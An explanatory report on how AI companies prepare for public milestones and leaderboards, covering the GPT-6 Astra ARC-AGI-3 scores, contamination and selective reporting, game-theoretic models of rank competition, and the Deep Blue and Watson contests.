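# How AI developers target public milestones, and what this does to evaluation

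## What counts as a public milestone, and how AI results are announced

A public milestone in AI is a result that outsiders would count as an achievement even before anyone reaches it, such as a win over a world champion, a gold medal at a mathematical olympiad or a record on a named test. Developers announce such results when they release new systems, now mostly in posts on their own websites rather than in scientific papers. Journalists, customers, investors and governments use them to judge what the systems can do. Because developers know in advance which results will impress people, they can prepare for those in particular. This may distort the public picture of AI, but it may also produce better AI, because practising for a test is one way to learn the subject it covers.

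Every milestone raises three questions that are easily confused: whether the result was real, whether the developer prepared for that test in particular, and whether the conclusion people drew from it was sound. Each question needs different evidence, and people can draw a wrong conclusion from a genuine result.

### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches human abilities in every area. Brockman was more careful about Astra itself, saying, "I think it might be about this model." He left users to decide and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," the only one of these remarks quoted in the headline.

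The most striking score at the launch was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out by trial and error, without instructions. The score compares the number of actions the player needs with a human baseline. ARC Prize, the foundation that built the test, ran Astra on it in two ways and reports both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000, with the foundation's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9%, for about $19,000, with software that used OpenAI's memory features, which keep the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

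OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, and a table listed its score of 99.9% beside 7.8% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote disclosed that Astra had run with two changed settings, which OpenAI said "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". The trade press mostly repeated the headline result. Techzine's *GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's answer to Fable, begins rolling out* listed the benchmark as "solved" and gave the same two scores, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reported that Astra had reached human parity on it.

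The same outlet later criticized the comparison in The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and admitted that its own coverage had left out the caveat. Sol's 7.8% came from the standard software, without the memory features. With that software for both models, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI had also tested Sol with the memory features in July, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that they raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public practice games. Sol did worse on the less public games that count for the main score, so its score there with the features on would probably have been under 38%. Astra was much better than Sol whether the features were off or on for both models, but the gap between 7.8% and 99.9% combines the effects of a better model and a change of software.

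The result was real, but it is harder to say whether OpenAI prepared for this benchmark in particular. Its staff studied the test five weeks before the launch and worked out which settings were lowering the score. They also argued, with some justification, that ChatGPT already runs with the higher-scoring settings, so the standard software tested the model under conditions no customer encounters. This doesn't show which games, if any, OpenAI used in training. ARC Prize called the result a "major milestone" but declined to call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world. "Human parity" is right in a narrow sense, because with OpenAI's memory features Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

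### Benchmarks, harnesses and what a test measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a standard benchmark for years, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. A record on a famous benchmark is a public milestone. Astra's 50% score on OpenAI's "Internal Design Tasks" is also a benchmark result, but it is hardly a public milestone because outsiders had no reason to be waiting for it.

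A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by benchmark score or by users' votes. In October 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, entered the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis in fourth place. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reports that it lost that place the following week, when the firm released a new version of the index.

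Elicitation means using prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing time to get a model's best performance. With the standard software, Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at the "low" setting for reasoning effort and 62.7% at the highest. The small print under OpenAI's launch table reads "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", so the table shows each model's best results, and customers may run the models at other settings.

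The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. It can affect the score more than the model's reasoning does. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% when it used OpenAI's memory features, far above its best result in the standard harness.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, describes a model that detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays with high accuracy. But researchers noticed that it was detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by over 20% when they excluded images that contained drains. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a survey of 445 language model benchmarks, more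 than half of which either relied on a contested definition of the ability being tested or did not define it.

### Four ways to a higher score

A hypothetical benchmark called the Ferry Test has 200 timetable puzzles for ferry ports. Each puzzle has a short description and a form to fill in, and software checks whether the timetable works. A developer wants to raise its model's score on the test. The model currently solves half of the puzzles. It would also solve half of any new puzzles of the same kind, and half of the planning jobs at real ports, which arrive as emails, spreadsheets and tide tables.

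Training on the test set, or contamination, means that the test's questions or answers get into the training data, by design or by accident. Suppose the training data includes 60 of the 200 puzzles, with their solutions. If the model recalls those 60 and solves half of the other 140, it scores 130 out of 200, or 65%, although its ability to solve new puzzles hasn't changed. Eriksson and colleagues describe a real case of this pattern from 2023, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems that had appeared on a programming-contest site before 5 September 2021, but none of the later ones.

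In training on the test task, the developer writes thousands of new puzzles in the same format as the test's 200 and trains the model on those, without using the 200 themselves. Suppose the model now solves 70% of the Ferry Test, 70% of fresh puzzles and 53% of real port jobs, because it mostly learned to handle the format. Testing it on fresh puzzles can expose contamination but not this kind of training. Branford and Kraft report a common suspicion that developers do something similar for SWE-Bench, a well-known coding benchmark, by choosing training examples that closely resemble its tasks.

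Selective reporting means publishing only the favourable models, runs, settings or benchmarks out of those tried. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model on 200 puzzles and publishes only the best score. If the true success rate is 50%, each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the highest of ten scores averages 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate, so the developer can expect to announce about 55%.

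The last way is to spend unusually large amounts on elicitation. Suppose a developer lets the model try each puzzle four times and submits whichever timetable passes the check. If each try independently has a 50% chance of success, the model fails only when all four tries fail, so its score rises from 50% to 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. Real models gain less, because a model that fails a puzzle once tends to fail it again. On SRE-Bench, a test of taking software apart to see how it works, OpenAI reported 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol in one attempt and 68.7% within four; independent tries would have given 96%. The spending can still be large. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark.

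| What the developer does | Ferry Test | Fresh puzzles, same format | Real port jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Trains on 60 of the test's puzzles | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| Trains on look-alike puzzles | 70% | 70% | 53% |
| Publishes the best of ten equal versions | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Pays for four checked attempts | 94% | 94% | 94% for a port that pays for and checks four attempts, otherwise 50% |

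A developer who knowingly trains a model on a benchmark's questions and then presents the score as a measure of ability is deceiving people. Doing so by accident isn't deception, but the public should still be told. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which only 9 of 30 models had any report on overlap between training and test data. It is also deceptive to present results from several models as if they came from one. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that the company's results for Llama 4 in 2025 "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks.

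Putting resources into elicitation is ordinary preparation, provided the developer states the conditions and treats rival models the same way. In a July 2024 essay, *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan found that OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o fell slightly short of this standard. OpenAI reported a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o on the multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, using a prompt that makes a model reason step by step, and compared it with rivals' scores obtained without such a prompt. GPT-4o scored 87.2% when tested by the rivals' method. The caption mentioned the prompt but obscured the fact that the rivals were tested without it.

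People disagree most about reporting the best of several runs and about training on the test task. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the Astra launch post and found that several scores had changed within hours. A draft for journalists had given 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra's score at its highest reasoning effort; the 99.9% comes from a run at a lower effort that happened to do better. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that companies can re-run tests under different conditions until the numbers improve, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI saw nothing unusual, since the final version of the model and the test set-up normally keep changing until the last days before a launch. Chen thinks companies should state what changed whenever they revise a score,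 which would take very little effort.

Sensible students practise on similar questions before an exam, and nobody calls it cheating. The problem arises when a developer uses the resulting score to claim a broader ability. In the example above, the developer could truthfully say that its model is good at Ferry Test puzzles, but a claim that the model can run a port would be supported by only three percentage points.

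### Goodhart's law and its limit

This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its usual wording in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Before anyone trained for the Ferry Test, a score of 50% corresponded to 50% on real jobs. Afterwards, a score of 70% corresponded to only 53%, so the test was still a measure of performance on real jobs, but a less accurate one.

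Machine learning has advanced enormously while relying on targets, although the law, taken strictly, would predict no progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes outperforming the best earlier result on a benchmark as the field's "iron rule", on which the case for a new method largely depends. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recalls the best-known example, from 2012, when an eight-layer neural network beat all other programs at ImageNet, an image-classification contest, and set off the "deep learning revolution". The contestants were aiming at a score, but the winning method turned out to be useful far outside the contest.

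The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, whom the magazine interviewed, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes critics' argument that researchers may build models that exploit quirks in the data, making scores misleading, especially when comparing humans with machines. Benchmarks can help the field advance and still give misleading scores. A target does little harm while the easiest way to raise the score is to improve the method, but it can do considerable harm once someone finds an easier way.

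### What a milestone brings, and why motive stays hidden

High leaderboard rankings help companies win customers and sometimes hire engineers and researchers, as Forlini notes, and OpenAI would like to be known for the best models before a possible stock-market flotation in 2027. Its next big launch, GPT-6.2, came in November 2026, two days before its rival Anthropic was expected to go public. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) ran under a headline about beating Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost; the lead was 5.5 points on one benchmark. Good scores do not guarantee a good reception, and Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Could Be the Real Winner in OpenAI's Latest Model Release*, judged from early reviews that the launch had failed to impress users.

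Milestones also affect a company's standing with governments. Branford and Kraft call AI a "(geo)political lever" and count public and institutional trust among the rewards for leading a benchmark. A company can also have an incentive to avoid a high score if it would trigger regulation or the safeguards in the company's own safety framework. These are all observers' judgements about what a milestone is worth, and none includes a figure for the value of a place in the ranking.

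A developer's incentives don't prove what it intended. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't check whether it included look-alike questions, and there is nearly always a possible innocent explanation. Many people also share the work. At OpenAI, different research teams calculate different scores and pass them to a central team. Of the changes Forlini found in the Astra post, some made Astra look better, OpenAI later reversed several, and two raised the scores of Anthropic's models. These changes could reflect haste or salesmanship. Chan warns that exaggerated claims need not be deliberate, since it is difficult to know how well a model performs. Branford and Kraft, who are much harsher on the industry, concede that widespread intentional misconduct is "hard, if not impossible, to prove".

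LeCun's remark about Llama 4 is a rare admission from someone who had worked at the company. In most cases there is evidence of an incentive and a result, but not of intent. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, is typical. OpenAI paid for its creation and promised only verbally not to train on the problems. It kept the partnership secret until December 2024, when it announced its o3 model with a high score on the test. Branford and Kraft call this a scandal, and it was an indefensible way to run a test, but they offer no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise.

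## Mathematical models of competition for rank

Outsiders can rarely tell what a developer intended, but they can work out what it would gain by preparing for a test. Several papers from 2026 do this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The papers disagree about whether competition for rank spoils the ranking, mostly because they differ in a few assumptions about what developers know and what their extra effort produces.

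### The game of Chen, Zhang and Hardt

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) describes a leaderboard as a two-stage game. The organiser first announces how it will test the models. The developers then simultaneously decide how much to prepare for that test.

Each developer has one model with a latent quality, θ, a single number that represents its general ability. The developers know one another's θ, but the organiser doesn't, so it needs a test. Each developer chooses an amount of benchmark-specific effort, e, such as the number of training steps it spends on questions that resemble the benchmark's. In the game, this effort raises the model's score on one benchmark without changing θ, which makes it a pure case of training on the test task.

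The score, v(θ, e), is a number between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues assume three things about it. First, a better model scores higher at equal effort. Second, effort has diminishing returns, and the score eventually levels off. Third, a weaker model needs extra effort to match a stronger one, and the extra effort required never shrinks as the target score rises. Most of the results depend on the third assumption.

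The leaderboard orders the models by score, and each rank brings a reward: R₁ for first place, R₂ for second and so on, with no rank worth more than the one above it. The reward stands for whatever a high place brings, such as users and publicity. Effort costs c(e), and the cost is convex, meaning that each additional step costs at least as much as the one before. A developer's utility is its reward minus its cost:

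U = R(rank) − c(e), where the rank depends on the score v(θ, Δ + e)

Δ is the amount of training on the benchmark's type of question that the organiser gives every model before scoring. On an ordinary leaderboard, Δ is zero. Suppose second place is worth $5 million to a company and third place is worth $2 million. If $1 million of extra training would lift its model from third to second, the company will pay for it, because its utility would rise from $2 million to $4 million.

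### Why a stable outcome ranks models correctly, and why there may be none

A Nash equilibrium is a stable set of choices, in the sense that no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Chen and colleagues first prove that in any equilibrium of their game, a weaker model never outscores a stronger one.

Suppose the weaker model did rank above the stronger one in equilibrium. Its developer must then think the lead worth the extra effort. But by the assumption about effort gaps, the stronger model's developer could make up that lead with no more effort, and would gain at least as much reward by doing so. That developer would therefore change its choice, so the outcome wasn't an equilibrium.

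A similar argument shows that the only possible equilibrium is one in which no developer prepares for the test. The weakest model comes last whether or not its developer prepares, so its developer saves the money. The developer of the next model up can then stay ahead without preparing, so it does the same, and this reasoning continues to the top of the ranking.

Whether that outcome really is stable depends on a comparison between neighbours in the ranking. Write eᵣ for the least effort with which the model in rank r could just overtake the model above it. If for any rank

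c(eᵣ) < Rᵣ₋₁ − Rᵣ

then overtaking costs less than it brings in, someone will do it, and the game has no equilibrium. One sentence in the paper blames rewards that are "sufficiently flat", but the theorem and its proof have it the other way round. The race starts when the step in reward is large compared with the cost of the climb.

Where the incentive to overtake is strongest depends on how rewards are distributed across ranks. If only first place is rewarded, the incentive is concentrated at the top, and if the first ten places are rewarded equally, it is concentrated around tenth and eleventh. If rewards decline gradually, nobody has much reason to overtake. A public milestone is close to the first case, since people remember the first system to beat a champion and few remember the second. Overtaking also takes little effort where scores are close together. Chen and colleagues expect this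 on old benchmarks where the leading models all do well, and on hard new ones where every model does badly.

### The race on Winogrande

Winogrande is a benchmark of sentences in which the reader must use common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on its training questions, using size as a stand-in for latent quality, and fitted a curve to each model's progress. They calculated that it would take 18 extra training steps, of eight examples each, to change the ranking.

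Suppose that each rank is worth the cost of 1,000 steps. The developer of a weaker model pays for 18 steps, overtakes the neighbouring model, and makes a profit equal to the cost of 982 steps. The neighbour's developer then pays for a few more steps and regains the higher rank. The two developers keep overtaking each other until the weaker model would need more than 1,000 steps to get ahead, at which point its developer stops spending. The stronger model's developer then has no reason to spend either, but once it stops, 18 steps are again enough to overtake its model, so the competition never reaches a stable outcome.

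Chen and colleagues propose to stop this race with tune-before-test, a rule under which the organiser gives every model the same task-specific training before scoring it. Earlier experiments had found that the rule makes rankings agree better across benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues examine how it affects incentives. Shared training uses up the easy gains, so further improvement takes much more training. After 3,000 shared steps on Winogrande, changing the ranking takes at least another 384,668 steps. With a rank still worth only 1,000, no developer does the extra training, and the models are ranked by quality.

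The larger number is extrapolated from the fitted curves and equals more than three million training examples. Anything above 1,000 would be enough, so its exact size hardly matters. The organiser could also manage with far fewer than 3,000 steps. Another example uses the pair of neighbours that is hardest to keep apart and again values a rank at 1,000 units of effort. For this pair, the paper estimates that about 4 units of shared training are enough to deter the weaker model's developer.

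*Leaderboard Incentives* shows that current benchmarks create games between developers with no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, where each developer settles on one definite amount of effort. The abstract leaves out the limit to pure strategies, which makes its claim too broad. Contests of this kind usually still have an equilibrium in which players choose at random among several amounts of effort.

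With the paper's own figures, such an equilibrium would barely distort the ranking, even though the developers never settle on fixed choices. If 4 shared units deter the weaker model's developer, the stronger model's developer can deter it by spending about 4 units itself. In a contest between those two alone, this guarantees the stronger model's developer a profit of about 996 out of 1,000. It won't accept less on average, so even when both choose at random, the stronger model must win at least about 99.6% of the time.

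That reassuring result depends on the effort gap growing quickly. Suppose the stronger model's lead stayed at 18 steps however long both models trained, which the paper's assumptions also allow. In the equilibrium where two developers choose at random, the weaker model would then win just under half the time, because both typically train for hundreds of steps and a lead of 18 makes little difference. Tune-before-test would be useless, since the weaker model would still need 18 steps to overtake after the shared training.

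The gap did widen among the Qwen2.5 models. The model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) needed more extra training to match the one with 7 billion at 88% accuracy than at 86%. But these models come from one family and differ mainly in size. The contest for first place is usually between rival companies' best models, which may be much closer to each other than a small Qwen is to a large one.

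### How well the other assumptions hold

The game gives each model one dominant ability. This assumption has some support, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Chen and colleagues also point out that θ can be a weighted sum of several abilities. The ranking is then correct only for the weights the benchmark implies, so a model that is best at mathematics could deservedly win a mathematics-heavy test and still be the wrong choice for a law firm.

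Many leaderboards combine dozens of datasets, so a developer has to choose which to prepare for. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats the datasets as voters and the models as candidates, so that training on a dataset amounts to bribing a voter. It examines how many datasets a developer must train on for its model to rank first. In the worst case, no efficient algorithm can find the smallest set of datasets that would suffice. This offers little protection in practice, because the paper calculates the minimum for each model, and a developer could also win with a larger set.

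Chen and colleagues also assume that developers know exactly how good their rivals' models are, but real companies prepare new models in secret, so their rivals often have to guess. Luck affects scores too. The model at the top of a leaderboard has probably been lucky as well as good, so its score probably exaggerates its ability. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this effect the winner's curse, and halving the exaggeration takes about four times as many test tasks. With secrecy and luck included, 18 steps of training would no longer guarantee a higher rank, but would only slightly improve the odds of one. The reward would then rise gradually with training, without the sharp jump that drives the race.

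In the game, every player moves once, but real developers submit new models repeatedly. Repetition could make things worse if a company keeps putting effort into small leads as rivals catch up, or better if it holds back because it expects them to retaliate. Chen and colleagues mention repeated submissions but don't model them.

Tune-before-test is difficult in practice because the organiser must be able to train every model on the list. Many leading commercial models are closed, so customers can send them questions but can't get at the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A company could do the shared training on its own servers, but the organiser would then be trusting a contestant to run part of the test. Language model benchmarks also usually come without training questions, so somebody would have to write them. For a one-off milestone, such as solving an open problem,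 there is nothing suitable to train on.

Chen and colleagues admit that the rule costs money and changes what the test measures, because a score after shared training partly reflects how well a model adapts to new material. This score suits a buyer who plans to train the model further, but a buyer who will use the model unchanged may prefer the ordinary score.

### When steeper prizes reduce gaming

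In the Winogrande race, a larger gap between rewards can only make matters worse. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Performance Manipulation*. They mainly consider human contestants, such as job applicants and entrants to machine-learning competitions, but they also list the race to develop large language models as an example.

Their contestants can make two kinds of effort. Creative effort, such as devising a new method, pays better for people with more ability. Mechanical effort, such as trying thousands of settings of a standard program, pays the same for everyone, and better AI tools make it more productive. A contestant's expected performance is the sum of the two:

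μ = ν(a, θ) + ξ(b; γ)

where a is creative effort, b is mechanical effort, θ is the contestant's ability and γ is the capability of the available AI tools. Actual performance varies around μ by luck. Contestants receive a prize for their rank and some benefit from the performance itself, such as a better reputation, and they pay a cost that depends on a + b.

Qiu and colleagues compare each contestant with the same person working without prizes. A contestant engages in "performance manipulation" if the contest increases their mechanical effort but not their creative effort. They prove that only the least able contestants do this.

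In the model, everyone aims for a higher performance when the prizes become steeper, meaning that the gaps between neighbouring ranks widen. For example, prizes of 6, 4, 3 and 0 are steeper than prizes of 6, 5, 4 and 3. Mechanical effort has diminishing returns, so contestants who have already tried all the promising settings gain more by spending their next hour on an idea. Some people who would have only tuned settings begin to do creative work, and the group of manipulators shrinks.

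Fewer people respond to the contest with mechanical effort alone, which is useful if the organiser wants new ideas. But mechanical effort doesn't necessarily fall. Contests raise it among contestants of low and middling ability, and steep enough prizes can push even the most able into it. Scores may still exaggerate ability as much as before.

Two assumptions explain most of the difference from Chen and colleagues. The first is that contestants don't know each other's ability and their performance depends partly on luck. Extra effort therefore improves a contestant's chances gradually, which lets Qiu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists. The second, more important assumption is that contestants can spend the extra effort on something valuable. Developers in the leaderboard game can spend it only on test preparation, so a larger reward can only lead to more test preparation.

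Real AI companies can both improve a model and prepare it better for the test. The effect of a bigger prize depends on which costs less at the margin. Qiu and colleagues warn that when AI tools become capable enough, mechanical effort drives out creative effort entirely, everyone performs alike, and results no longer separate the able from the rest. A tool that could easily write endless questions resembling those on a benchmark might have the same effect on the benchmark's results.

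They also looked for the two kinds of effort in 28 contests between 2010 and 2021 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. They used a language model to count creative and mechanical techniques in about 1,500 entrants' code. Entrants whom Kaggle rates as more expert used roughly 50% more creative techniques and about as many mechanical ones. This supports the distinction between the two, but the code came from the 3% of entries that were public, and people who share their code may well work differently from those who don't. Kaggle's rating also depends on how popular a person's shared code is.

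### Entering the same model several times

Developers can also climb a leaderboard without any extra training, by entering more models. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, study this on platforms where the ranking comes from users' votes. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which shows a user answers from two unnamed models and asks which is better. It converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in which the chance that model j beats model k is

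exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rⱼ) + exp(Rₖ))

where R now stands for a model's quality. The differences are small. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the top model beat the one in 20th place only 58% of the time, so a little luck in the voting could move a model several places.

A developer who enters a second copy of a model gets a second chance to rank high by luck. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. Suppose ten developers each enter one model and all ten are equally good, so each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, the ranking has 14 models and that developer's chance rises to 5/14, or 36%. The arithmetic is similar to that of publishing the best of ten test runs, but here all the runs are public, so this is a separate problem from companies testing variants privately and releasing only the best.

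An extra copy also changes the competition that every other model faces, which can help or hurt its developer. Hays and colleagues prove that this effect is small when there are many models and many votes. An extra copy then helps the developer whenever the model has a real but uncertain chance of winning a ranking that the developer cares about. A model that is sure to win or sure to lose isn't worth copying.

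In simulations that treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true qualities, a single extra copy lifted some models by seven places or more. The gains were largest in specialised rankings such as coding, which had fewer than 30 votes for each pair of models, and much smaller in the main text ranking. Models at the very top gained little because they had hardly any room to rise.

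*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) finds that the other effect, the change in competition, isn't always small. Adding ten copies of whichever model was most favourable to a chosen target usually raised the target by one to seven places, and one model jumped from 19th to 4th. Ordinary releases can unintentionally have a similar effect. The presence or absence of a whole family of models moved others by up to four places. The Claude models had the strongest influence, probably because one of them had taken part in 14,000 comparisons, far more than any other model. The effect may look smaller in Hays and colleagues' analysis because they assume that every pair of models receives the same number of votes.

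A proposed correction called You-Rank-We-Rank requires each developer to rank its own models, and no model may then score higher than any model its developer placed above it. Suppose a company enters two copies of a model, A and B, and ranks A first. If the votes give A 1,490 points and B 1,510, the rule cuts B to 1,490. If A gets 1,510 and B gets 1,490, both scores stand. Because the company had to choose between the copies in advance, its best score is A's in either case, the same as if it had entered only one.

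The rule is much more practical than tune-before-test because the organiser doesn't need access to the models or need to know which entries are copies. In the simulations, it removed nearly all the gain from copying. It also made the overall ranking more accurate, even when developers made a fair number of mistakes in ordering their own models.

However, developers may sometimes have a reason to lie about which of their models is better. A company might have a closed model and a slightly weaker open one that is a contender in the ranking of open models. If it truthfully names the closed model as better, an unlucky result for that model also lowers the open one. The company might protect the open model by placing it first. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the rule separately within each ranking. Truthful ordering is then the best strategy for a company that enters each model once, but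 two models could appear in a different order in different rankings. In another version, the rule applies only to models whose scores are too close to separate statistically, so a false ordering can't override a large number of votes.

Neither version deals with copies that arrive one after another. A developer could enter a copy, wait for its score, then enter another and rank it above all the earlier ones, repeating this until a copy scored well by luck. Stopping this would probably require a rule about when developers may revise their orderings.

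Luck distorts a leaderboard even if every developer enters only one model and doesn't prepare for the benchmark. The method in *SOTA or Luck?* lowers scores that have probably benefited from selection and groups models into tiers when the data can't separate them. Tiers might also weaken the incentive to overtake, because a tiny lead would no longer earn a higher place. Developers would still have a reason to compete near the boundary between tiers, though, and a statistical correction for luck doesn't remove gains from targeted training.

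### Do competitors become alike?

A shared leaderboard could also lead developers to build the same kind of model. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studies a game in which each developer divides its investment among several abilities, such as mathematics, coding and science. A developer's reward is its average chance of beating a rival, weighted by each ability's importance to the evaluator, minus the cost of its investment.

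This reward rises smoothly with ability. A slightly better model wins slightly more comparisons, and its reward doesn't jump when it passes a rival. A stable outcome therefore exists as long as returns to investment diminish fast enough. The contrast with the Winogrande race suggests that much of the instability comes from rewarding rank. If customers looked at win rates rather than rank, a tiny lead would add very little to the reward.

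Whether the models end up alike depends partly on each developer's strengths. Developers with the same strengths have an equilibrium in which they make the same investments and build models with the same profile. If one has a large enough advantage in mathematics and another in coding, each may specialise. But in one numerical example, two developers with very different methods build models with almost identical profiles, because the evaluator's weights make the same balance of abilities worthwhile for both.

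Raman and colleagues compared this with Arena's ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. Developers improved more in categories where they were further behind. An extra 10 points of lag went with an extra 4.8 points of improvement at the next release. But some relative strengths and weaknesses lasted. Cohere's models kept doing better in creative writing than their overall level would predict, and Anthropic's kept doing worse in the English category. Overall performance converged between July 2024 and September 2026, as the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53% and the gap between the leader and the 50th shrank by 66%.

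Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't show whether leaderboards caused any of this. Companies also copy each other's published methods and hire each other's staff, which would bring their models closer together even without leaderboards. Whatever the cause, close competition makes the other problems in this area worse. The closer two models are, the less effort it usually takes for one to overtake the other, and Hays and colleagues found that copies help most where many models have similar scores. First place becomes easier to take through targeted preparation or luck, and it becomes weaker evidence of which model is better.

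The evaluator can still influence what companies compete on, because a category with more weight attracts more investment. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, work out what the weights should be if the aim is to benefit society. They treat a developer as a cautious contractor that dislikes gambling on training runs. For a benchmark with a single question, the best weight is

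v = xw / (x + rs)

where w is the social value of doing better on the question, x is how readily effort improves the result, s is the amount of random variation in it, and r is the developer's dislike of risk. If the result is easy to improve and hardly varies by chance, the weight is close to the full social value. If x happens to equal rs, the weight is half of that. An ordinary average, which gives every question the same weight, is right only by coincidence.

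Effort here can produce something useful, unlike preparation in the leaderboard game, so the organiser wants developers to respond to the test and tries to steer them in a good direction. Haupt and colleagues applied this idea to a standard collection of benchmarks, estimating social value from a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to take over or assist with. Few questions had much to do with those tasks, and the mathematics questions had especially little. Training on example answers was the easiest way to improve on half of the questions, while the broad initial training that gives a model its general knowledge was the easiest on only 14%. Equal weights would therefore tend to reward training on example answers at the expense of broad initial training.

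These estimates come from models of at most 4 billion parameters, and the costs may differ for the largest models. The social values are also debatable. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that workers' preferences leave out consumers, scientific users and safety, and mathematics questions might do much better if scientists chose the weights.

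## Case reports: board games, quiz shows, video games and forecasting contests

A company that enters its system in a contest against people can usually negotiate the rules, which it can't do on a leaderboard. In the famous contests, the developer chose the game, often chose the opponent, and could stop playing once it had won. The playing conditions therefore matter as much as the final score in judging what a victory proves.

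### Deep Blue

IBM hired the computer scientists Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell in 1989 to build a chess computer that could beat the best human player. According to *Deep Blue*, IBM's own history of the project, the world champion, Garry Kasparov, won the first match against the computer 4–2 in February 1996. Before the second match, in New York in May 1997, IBM improved the machine's endgame databases and its formula for judging positions, hired more grandmasters as advisers, and developed ways to disguise its strategy. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and won 3.5–2.5. C. J. Tan of IBM said afterwards that Kasparov had prepared to play a computer, but "we programmed it to play like a grandmaster".

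The games used normal tournament time limits, but the two sides had unequal chances to prepare. IBM could study Kasparov's whole career, but refused his request for Deep Blue's recent practice games. The rules also let IBM adjust the program between games. After losing the second game, Kasparov suspected that a human had intervened and demanded the machine's logs, which IBM published only later. In *Deep Thinking* (2017), he concluded that Deep Blue hadn't cheated, but still thought IBM had behaved badly.

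Deep Blue did beat Kasparov, but six games were too few to show that it was the better player. Three were draws, and Deep Blue won two of the other three. An equally strong player would win at least two of three decisive games half the time. More games would have settled the question, but IBM declined Kasparov's request for another match and retired the machine. IBM mentions the retirement and the machine's move to the Smithsonian museum, but not the request.

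Later chess programs became far stronger than any human, so the public was right about where computer chess was heading. There was much less support for the broader conclusion that computers were catching up with human intelligence, because a program that searches chess positions can do nothing else. IBM credits Deep Blue with advances in financial modelling, data mining and drug development, but the company's examples mostly concern fast parallel computing, which is useful in all those fields. IBM names no product that used the chess program's methods.

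### Watson

IBM also chose its next big contest, the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the show's producers agreed to take part. In 2007 a team under David Ferrucci began work on Watson, which searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored them by many methods and estimated how likely the best one was to be right. The team tuned Watson on clues from past shows and had it play practice games against former contestants. In February 2011 Watson won $77,147 over two games, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter, the show's two most successful champions.

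Watson received each clue as text and had no internet connection, and the producers left out clues that relied on sound or pictures. It pressed a real buzzer, but with a speed and consistency that people can't match. All three contestants probably knew most of the answers, so buzzer speed strongly affected the totals. The money won therefore overstates how much better Watson was at answering questions.

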